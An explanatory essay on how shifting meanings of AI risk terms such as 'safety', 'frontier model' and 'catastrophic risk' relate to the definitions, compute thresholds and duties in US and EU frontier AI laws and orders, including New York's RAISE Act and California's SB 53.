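# How Changes in the Meaning of AI Risk Terms Shape Legislation

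## What a change of meaning is, and where a law keeps its meanings

Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The rules rely on words such as "safety", "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". Researchers, companies and lawmakers have used these words in different senses, and those senses have changed over time. New York has already changed its wording once. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, and forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency*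 (2026), defines "catastrophic risk" instead, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and drops the ban on deployment.

The word sounds graver, the number of victims is lower, and the prohibition is gone. These changes do not all point in the same direction, and looking at the parts of a law separately helps show which changes mattered.

### Four places where a law can change

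The parts are easier to see in a rule about dams than in one about AI. Suppose a legislature enacts this (invented) clause:

> The owner of a large dam shall not fill it if doing so would create a severe hazard. "Large dam" means a dam more than 30 metres high. "Severe hazard" means a risk of a flood that kills 100 or more people.

"Severe hazard" is a *label*, a phrase the legislature has chosen to define. The *statutory definition* is the passage that sets what the label covers in this law, here a flood with 100 deaths. The *threshold* is the quantity above which the rule applies, here 30 metres. The *duty* is what the law requires someone to do or not to do, here to leave the dam empty. The legislature can change any one of these without changing the other three.

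| What changes | New wording | What happens to dam owners |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Severe hazard" becomes "catastrophic hazard" throughout | Nothing: same dams, same floods, same ban |
| Statutory definition | "100 or more people" becomes "more than 50 people" | The same owners face a ban that now covers smaller floods |
| Threshold | 30 metres becomes 60 metres | Owners of dams over 30 and up to 60 metres high drop out of the law |
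| Duty | "Shall not fill it" becomes "shall publish a plan for managing any severe hazard" | An owner may fill a dangerous dam after publishing a plan |

The division is a little artificial, since a threshold is normally part of a definition (the 30 metres are part of the definition of "large dam") and the 100 deaths are a number too. Thresholds still deserve their own name because the height determines who must comply, whereas the death toll determines which harms they must consider. Legislatures also sometimes let an agency adjust the first kind of number while keeping control of everything else.

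The parts also interact, because a definition has practical force only through the duties that use it. If the clause is a ban, halving the death toll in the definition could keep a dam empty, but if the duty is only to publish a plan, the same change just makes the plan longer. A legislature can therefore widen a definition and weaken the law in a single vote, and someone who compared only the definitions would think the law had become stricter.

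Some words in a law have no definition. The original RAISE Act's ban depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable", which the act did not define. Someone, probably a court, would have had to decide later what it meant. Outside usage gets into a law most easily through undefined words. A definition keeps it out, at least for a time. If every AI researcher began using "catastrophic risk" to mean stock market losses, New York's threshold of more than 50 people would still apply until the legislature amended it.

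Leaving a central term undefined also causes problems. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the meaning of "frontier model" is not self-evident. If a law regulated such models without defining them, cautious companies might do more than it required, others might break it by accident, and litigation over its scope would cost both sides money.

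### How meanings drift

*Drift* is a change in what people take a term to cover, either over time or from one community to another. The term may widen to include new kinds of harm or milder harm, or it may narrow. People may also drop the term and use a different one for the same purpose.

The distinction between the two kinds of widening comes from psychology. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that six of the discipline's terms (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) had come to cover much more than they once did. He called the spread to new kinds of phenomena "horizontal" creep and the spread to less extreme phenomena "vertical" creep.

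The word "bullying" has undergone both vertical and horizontal creep. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) recounts that psychologists in the 1970s used it for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Vertical creep relaxed those conditions, so that the word could also cover a single act, an unintended act, or an act aimed at an equal or a superior. Horizontal creep extended the word to adults in workplaces, to shunning as well as intimidation, and to messages sent online.

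Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has crept in both directions in discussions of AI, and they collect explanations for creep. Some scholars point to a growing sensitivity to risk in Western societies. Others note that new things need names, as cyberbullying did, or that political actors deliberately stretch a concept to make a problem look more serious. Fearnley and Habli report that most scholars of creep see both good and bad in it. A wider concept can reveal suffering that people used to overlook, but it can also make the worst cases seem ordinary by grouping them with mild ones.

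Haslam's theory covers only expansion, so narrowing and replacement need separate treatment. Narrowing is common in ordinary language. The English word "deer", for example, once referred to animals in general. Replacement is harder to interpret, because a new word may cover exactly what the old one did, or more, or less. New York replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and the two labels alone don't show whether the law's coverage grew or shrank.

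Drift in Haslam's sense builds up through the habits of many speakers, whereas a statutory definition changes on a known date because particular people rewrote it. New York's step from 100 victims to just over 50 resembles vertical creep, since milder events now qualify, but that is weak evidence that looser talk about catastrophe caused the change. Copying California's law would produce the same result, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's amended law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's. Showing that drift shaped a law requires some evidence that the people who wrote the text were following the changed usage and would have written something different without it.

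### Foundation models, training compute and thresholds

Most of the laws in question apply to a particular kind of AI model. Developers *train* a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs improve. A *foundation model* is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. New York's amended law adds that the developer must have designed it for "generality of output". The model behind a general chatbot fits this description because it can translate a letter, write a computer program and summarise a contract, but a model trained only to find fractures in X-rays does not. "Frontier model" loosely means one of the most advanced foundation models at a given time. The models that qualify change as newer ones appear, so this definition doesn't work as a legal test on its own.

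Lawmakers have mostly made it usable by counting arithmetic operations. *Training compute* is the number of these operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The threshold that recurs in American laws is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to complete that many.

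For a standard language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens in the training data)

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be just under it.

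The developer chooses both quantities before training begins, so it can work out in advance whether the law will cover the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists this as an advantage of compute thresholds, along with the fact that others can measure and verify the figure. The weakness is that compute measures danger only indirectly. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous. As training methods become more efficient, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. The 30-metre threshold for dams has a similar weakness, since height is easy to measure but a low dam directly above a town may be more dangerous than a taller one elsewhere.

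### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

Where a definition sits determines who can change it, and how fast. A *statute* is a law that a legislature enacts. In American usage a *regulation* is a rule that a government agency issues, generally under powers that a statute has given it. An *executive order* is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it rests on powers that the president already holds under the Constitution or existing statutes. (European usage differs. The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU enacted it as legislation, so for present purposes it belongs with the statutes.)

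*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out the trade-off between defining a term in a statute and defining it in an agency regulation. Agencies can write more detailed definitions than legislatures, draw on specialist staff, and revise the definitions more easily. Statutes are slow and politically difficult to pass, but they have more democratic legitimacy and are better protected in court, since some legal challenges that could invalidate a regulation are not available against a statute. An agency can interpret or sharpen a statutory definition but generally cannot override it.

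Many schemes combine the two. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the accompanying threshold of $100 million in training costs, which was fixed in the statute. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the compute threshold as technology changes.

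Executive orders are the quickest to write and the easiest to revoke. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 broadly described a "dual-use foundation model", directed the Department of Commerce to write more exact technical conditions, and set a threshold of 10^26 operations to apply until then. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office. This also removed the definition, and it did not require a vote in Congress.

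President Trump's order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the label "covered frontier model" but leaves its meaning to a classified process. The order sets no numerical threshold and lists no dangerous abilities. It tells officials to develop the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the threshold, and it leaves the designation to the director of the National Security Agency. The public therefore can't read the test that a model must meet to be covered. The stakes for developers are limited, because they take part voluntarily and the order expressly declines to authorise any mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

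### What a drafting history contains

A *drafting history* is the series of versions that a text went through, together with the committee reports, official statements and other documents that explain the changes. The versions are the most reliable part, because anyone who compares two of them can establish exactly which words changed. New York's 2025 bill is numbered 6953--B because lawmakers amended and reprinted it twice, and its header records both rounds. New York also underscores new text in its bills and puts deleted law in brackets.

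The RAISE Act seems to have been rewritten because of both unclear wording and political bargaining. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the accompanying memorandum objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the governor reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto it, then settled with the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores.

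Both accounts can be true. A signing memorandum is good evidence of the reason a governor wanted on record, but weaker evidence of what influenced the negotiation. The difference is larger than usual in New York because its procedure allows *chapter amendments*, in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass a second bill with the agreed changes. Those changes are public, but much of the negotiation over them took place in private.

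### The laws, bills and orders by date

Two of the eight texts below are bills that have not become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the FRONTIER Act among three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026.

- October 2023: President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models".
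- August 2024: The EU AI Act entered into force, with a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk".
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have regulated "covered models".
- September 2025: Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- December 2025: Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, and in March 2026 the amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.
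- June 2, 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models".
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).
- July 23, 2026: House members proposed the federal FRONTIER Act, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026); a revised version followed in November.

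## Three views on whether the words matter

These eight texts use different terms for the danger and impose different duties on developers. People who study the laws, or who fought over them, disagree about how the terms and duties are related. Some think the accepted meaning of a word such as "safety" determines which harms a law covers, so changing the meaning changes the law. Another view is that a law's effects depend on thresholds and duties that legislators settle by bargaining, and hardly at all on the labels. Laws may also shape what the terms mean, as one legislature enacts a definition, others copy it, and common usage comes to follow the copies.

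### Meaning shapes law

The legal argument for this view appears in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, which warns that the choice of term "may make or break the resulting legal regime". The review describes two ways this can happen. Before anyone drafts a bill, a definition steers attention. AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, for instance, while policymakers more often compare it with human performance, and that may incline them to legislate against future threats. Once a law is in force, courts in many jurisdictions read its terms in their ordinary meaning, which may not be what experts meant by them. (The review also concedes that few problems yield to "haggling over words" alone.)

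People who apply this view to "safety" disagree about whether the word has become too narrow or too broad. Some complain that a focus on catastrophe has excluded everyday harm from its meaning, while others complain that including everyday harm has diluted it.

### The complaint that "safety" became too narrow

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made this complaint early, in July 2023, when Britain was planning an AI safety summit. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), they observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They concluded that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could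 limit the dangers.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Blueprint with California's SB 1047. Under the heading "Safe and Effective Systems", the Blueprint covered limits on data use, independent audits and harms such as discrimination. SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could therefore count as safe under one and unsafe under the other. For example, SB 1047 would not cover a hiring model that marks down women, while a model that follows the Blueprint could still cause a catastrophe. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate under it, and wants lawmakers to keep asking whose safety they mean.

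This shows that two senses existed side by side, but not that one displaced the other in law, because the Blueprint was never legally binding.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made this charge against SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's sponsor, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and objected that it largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported the bill but, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, feared that people would forget these other harms once the fight over it ended, whether or not it became law.

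State legislators did address these harms. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, 38 states passed more than 100 AI-related laws in the year leading up to California's SB 53, and most of these dealt with consumer protection and bias. While California's legislature debated SB 1047, it was also considering bills on deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions. A state can pass a narrow safety law alongside laws that never use the word "safety", so the complaint about crowding out seems weaker for legislation than for the attention of researchers and officials.

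Silva and Oduro (2026) tried to measure that attention in *Whose Safety?*. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% between 2020 and 2025, passing the share that dealt with ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

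Part of that contrast comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They had the model put each paper in exactly one class. Their definition of ethics research included discrimination, while their definition of safety research listed misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper about racial bias would usually be classed as ethics, whatever its authors called it. The growth in safety papers is better evidence of a shift, though ethics research could also have grown, but more slowly.

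Critics of narrowing have a stronger case within a single statute. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that SB 53 protects only employees whose work concerns the risk of "critical safety incidents", and that the dangers they may report are those arising from "catastrophic risk". That provision doesn't protect an engineer who warns that a model is turning down Black loan applicants, although other California law might. Here the definition determines who has a right. But legislators chose it deliberately, and Luskin's example doesn't show whether they would have chosen differently if "safety" had meant something broader to the people around them.

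Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, have a different objection. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its demanding requirements.

In safety engineering, as they describe it, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. Engineers turn such limits into requirements for equipment. For example, a protective system at "safety integrity level 2" may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system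 in a particular setting meets its limit.

Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target that should already exist. This leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. They find a similar shift in the meaning of "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, the term means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, but AI companies use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.

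Their paper mostly concerns military AI, but the argument also applies to laws about company frameworks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta's comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI, most of the legislation has developers set their own risk thresholds. If a company understands "safety" more loosely than an engineer would, such a law gives the looser meaning practical force without defining the word. This is probably the best case for the view that meaning shapes law, because it involves no change to the statute.

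Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, doubted that a broader definition of AI safety would fix any of these problems. Vice President Kamala Harris had just defined the term to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, argued that even this definition would confine remedies to audits, standards and reporting, leaving surveillance and the decline of workers' power untouched. As a precedent, Chen cited the Truman administration's "right to safety", which promised Black Americans protection from "lawless violence". According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, whose account Chen follows, that wording made *lawful* violence look legitimate and turned reform into a project of modernising the police. The frontier AI laws enacted since Chen wrote consist largely of frameworks, reports and audits,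 but they also use narrow definitions, so we can't tell from them whether broad ones would have led to the same remedies.

### The complaint that "safety" became too broad

Albergotti (2024) reported the opposite complaint in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction, wanted different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because they are different problems that need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group long concerned with existential risk, said that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes: "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have."

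Albergotti also pointed to the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm. If the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, Albergotti argued, it would probably do all of these badly.

Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that a broad definition mixes political subjects, such as content moderation, with uncontroversial ones, such as bioweapons, and could lead conservatives to see all AI safety as "woke AI". Lawmakers who dislike one part of the definition may then reject the rest. Yudkowsky and the investor Mike Solana suggested that the other side was blurring the term on purpose. Yudkowsky presented this as a guess, and neither gave evidence of anyone's intentions.

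Nelson rejected the premise, telling Albergotti that work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023. Albergotti says that a small group of people concerned with catastrophe had used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the previous decade, while people working on bias saw themselves as belonging to other fields. Both accounts may be accurate about different communities. If so, the two sides disagree about whether "safety" has widened or narrowed because each starts from its own usage.

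Some defenders of the broad sense don't rely on history. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that every effort to prevent harm from AI should be judged on its merits, without first sorting the harms into safety and non-safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) models its approach on Ralph Nader's. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Nader pressed the car industry to treat safety as reducing harm to passengers and pedestrians.

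When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, a change that both sides thought significant. The institute would now focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons and fraud, and Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes that bias and freedom of speech were explicitly out of scope. The Independent reported that experts were alarmed, but Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* welcomed a return to catastrophic and existential risks after "overwhelming pressure" in 2023 to include bias and ethics. The US government renamed its own institute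 a few months later, and Carvao (2025) commented that "language is never neutral" in governing AI.

On each of these readings, the name reflected real priorities. But the British institute tests and studies models and does not regulate companies, so its new name did not change any developer's legal duties, though it may have changed what the institute's researchers work on.

### Bargaining shapes law

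Nobody seems to have argued explicitly that labels have no effect on legislation, but evidence from several authors can be read that way. Caroli and Mehta record that "safety" has faded from official language. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India a year later. Yet during the same period, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

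Different terms can also address much the same problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats "dual-use foundation model", "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and "frontier model" as attempts to deal with the same difficulties, which the most advanced models raise and simpler ones don't. The terms differ in the tests that define them. A definition can use the model's capabilities, the risks it creates, how well regulators understand it, how widely people use it, or technical inputs such as training compute.

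Conversely, one label can cover different models. SB 1047 regulated "covered models" throughout, but the definition changed. In May 2024, the term included any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or was likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required models to meet a cost test as well as the compute test. If a developer spent $60 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations after chips had become cheaper, the May version would cover the model, but the final version would not because the training cost was too low.

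A numerical threshold can matter more than any of this wording. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Caroli and Mehta report that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 raises the number of models above it from three to about eighteen.

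Governor Newsom asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) when he vetoed SB 1047. The report treats the question of which entities must comply with which obligations as the central problem in designing a rule, and sets out four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Purpose it suits | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
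| The developer | Staff numbers or revenue | Sparing small companies | Before training |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | A cheap first screen for models that may need scrutiny | Before training |
| The model's abilities | Results on tests of hacking ability | Preventing misuse | After training |
| The model's effects | Number of commercial users | Limiting large-scale disruption | After release |

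They recommend starting with the rule's purpose and choosing a threshold to fit it, then checking whether anyone can measure the quantity and whether outsiders can verify it. They advise against using compute alone. They caution against generic thresholds based on the developer's size, because a small company can build an influential model and a huge company from another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

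The legislature followed only some of this advice. SB 53 combines compute with the developer's revenue. During drafting, legislators raised the revenue figure for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million and dropped mandatory independent audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained these amendments, along with narrower definitions, as a response to "opposition concerns", which means they came from bargaining. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also credits the compute and revenue figures with giving the law its "clear and narrow scope", and that praise would apply equally well if the law had used a different term for the danger.

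The difficulty for this view is that somebody has to decide what the threshold is for. Bommasani and colleagues match tests of dangerous abilities to preventing misuse, and measures of use to preventing widespread harm. A legislator who hears "safety" and thinks of bioweapons will want the tests, while one who thinks of biased hiring software will want to count the people it affects. The meaning of "safety" could therefore influence the choice of threshold before anyone argues about the number, and a record of the bargaining might not show this influence.

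### Law shapes meaning

Caroli and Mehta come closest to the view that law influences language, although their claim is more limited. They observe that bills in several states grew more alike as they moved through the legislatures, and that New York and Massachusetts shifted quickly towards SB 53 once California had settled its text. They suggest this "may reflect a 'lock-in effect'". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement had described the law as a blueprint for other states.

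An enacted definition could become hard to replace. A company writes its compliance documents around the first law. When a second state drafts a bill, the company can say that it already follows California's definition and that a different one would mean doing the work twice. The second state's drafters can also borrow text that has already passed a governor's review, and if they do, a third state will have two laws to match.

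The Biden executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold is no longer in force, but Caroli and Mehta find that most of the state bills still use the threshold as their reference point. They add that European negotiators used it as a benchmark while working on their own, lower number.

Lock-in is a problem if the first definition was poor. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade as ordinary computers overtook it, and that the controls became less and less effective.

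Still, similar texts don't prove that one law shaped another. Caroli and Mehta themselves attribute most of the convergence to "coevolution", in which the same people and companies took part in several processes at once. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of another working group on the code. A few developers lobbied nearly everywhere. If the same people bring the same ideas to Sacramento and Brussels, the laws will be similar even if neither side copies the other's wording.

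Caroli and Mehta find much more agreement on how to govern a model (write a framework, publish it, assess risks, reduce them) than on which models and harms to cover. The American laws cover only disasters that kill or injure dozens of people or cost more than $1 billion. A "serious incident" under the European rules can be one death, a violation of fundamental rights or damage to the environment.

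The view's last step, that law stabilises usage, has the least support. Caroli and Mehta describe lock-in as something that happens between bills. Showing that law stabilises usage would require evidence that researchers or companies are giving up their own senses of "catastrophic risk" in favour of California's, and the comparison of statutes doesn't address that.

### Four questions that separate the views

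The successive drafts of these laws can help decide between the three views, because the views predict different answers to four questions.

| Question | Meaning shapes law | Bargaining shapes law | Law shapes meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the meaning moved? | Yes, and before the legal text changed. Critics of narrowing expect a move towards catastrophe; critics of widening expect a move towards bias and content. | Perhaps, but it makes little difference to developers. | Yes, until a legislature enacts a definition, and much less afterwards. |
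| Did duties move with it? | Yes. Duties follow whichever harms the word now covers. | Only by coincidence. Duties can weaken under an old label or survive under a new one. | Yes, when later legislatures copy the definition and the duty together. |
| What caused the change? | New usage among researchers, companies or officials. | Objections from companies and governors, and the need for votes. | An earlier law. |
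| Who controls the meaning after enactment? | Whoever interprets the words or fills them in: courts, agencies, and developers writing their own frameworks. | Whoever can change a threshold or enforce a duty. | The legislature that defined the term first, until others depart from it. |

It is much easier to check whether duties changed than why they changed, because the drafts are public and dated. New York replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and dropped its ban on deployment, which is consistent with all three views. If a drafter said that "critical harm" had come to mean the wrong thing, that would support the view that meaning shapes law. If developers or the governor demanded the ban's removal and didn't care what the harm was called, that would point to bargaining. Wording that matches California's line for line would suggest copying, but the governor may have insisted on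 California's text because it contained no ban, in which case the copying was part of the bargain.

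## How "safety" and "alignment" changed, and which senses reached the law

Whether the meaning of "safety" has changed depends on which earlier meaning one compares it with. Fearnley and Habli, who argue that it has gradually changed, start from safety science, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear power and transport. The usual definition in that discipline is that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.

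That definition allows for some risk but leaves out some harms altogether. An engineer using it would call a train unsafe if its brakes injured passengers, but wouldn't ordinarily call a ticket machine unsafe for working only in English, though that may be unfair.

Fearnley and Habli chose this baseline partly because international standards already use it, including IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Many researchers also describe AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, and engineers agree on the definition closely enough that departures from it are noticeable.

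### How far "safety" has spread

Fearnley and Habli find that systemic injustice and existential risk are the two main additions on the horizontal axis, where a concept expands to cover new kinds of harm. For injustice, they cite a document in which Britain's AI Safety Institute counted "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among safety concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the government in 2023 to adopt an "expansive" definition of safety, with examples ranging from self-driving car crashes to poor labour practices among AI suppliers.

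On existential risk, they cite groups such as the European Network for AI Safety, which describes its subject as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI. They count existential risk as a new kind of harm, not just more of the old kind, because it includes humanity losing the power to shape its own future.

"Safety" has expanded vertically to include milder harm to mental health. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma. Newer AI research adds anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots, and some researchers want safety tests to include a mental health benchmark. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this change to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike a turbine, can hold long personal conversations with a depressed user. An effect that is mild for most people may be serious for a few vulnerable ones.

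Their main example of vertical creep in legislation is weaker than it looks. They quote the EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems as covering "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The adopted Act requires "significant harm", which can include psychological harm but would hardly cover mild distress.

The study is conceptual, and its evidence is a set of quotations that Fearnley and Habli selected. They didn't count how often people used "safety" in each sense, or in which years, so the quotations show that some prominent speakers use the word broadly, but not that most do or that the broad use is growing.

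The choice of baseline also affects the result. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that their comparison covers differences between safety in general and AI safety, as well as change over time. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, finds that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety". So at least part of the apparent creep, like the dispute Albergotti reported, comes from two communities starting with different senses of "safety".

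Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the wider concept is better. They argue that it could improve safety cases because a developer who can no longer assume that everyone takes harm to mean physical injury has to specify which harms it has considered and for whom it has reduced them. But they quote John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite work on "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety, which is easier to do when "safety" covers almost any desirable property.

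### Rival definitions of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition people ought to use, and they compare three.

- On the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the harm.
- The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

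Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but behave as though a narrower one were true. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for instance, opened with a definition that covered accidents, misuse and other harms, then added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

They judge the three definitions by how well each explains what existing research has in common and by how much harm it would help prevent. On the first criterion, they argue that catastrophic and everyday harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily split research on that problem, and the Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would have reasons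 to seek power.

To judge which definition best serves the goal of preventing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community that follows the Safety Conception does best because it funds projects solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. In response to the worry that work on catastrophe would lose out, they say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it would not prevent the most harm.

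This second argument is close to true by definition, because a community that ranked projects accurately by the harm they prevent would prevent more harm than one that ignored some projects. But it is unclear how well real funders and officials rank them. Someone who thinks people habitually neglect unprecedented dangers could favour a narrower field to correct for this.

The Safety Conception is also a definition for a research field, and it would work badly in a statute. A funder can consider each project as it arrives, but a company that could be fined needs to know beforehand which harms count. Legislators who accepted everything in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper would therefore still have to list those harms in the law.

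### From "safety" to "security"

The British and American governments gave reasons for renaming their AI institutes in 2025, which can be compared with what the institutes did afterward. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change on February 14. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

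Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more detail on why "safety" had been dropped from the institute's name, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle's department would remain responsible for bias and was funding technical and social remedies through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Kyle added that risks might come not only from people misusing models but also from "the models themselves", which is a central worry in the older AI safety literature.

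Kyle said publicly that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a statement that it would not focus on bias. Both could be true if the institute had never done much work on bias, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, had included bias in the remit, alongside humanity losing control of AI completely. The renaming narrowed the institute's stated purpose and probably changed its daily work much less.

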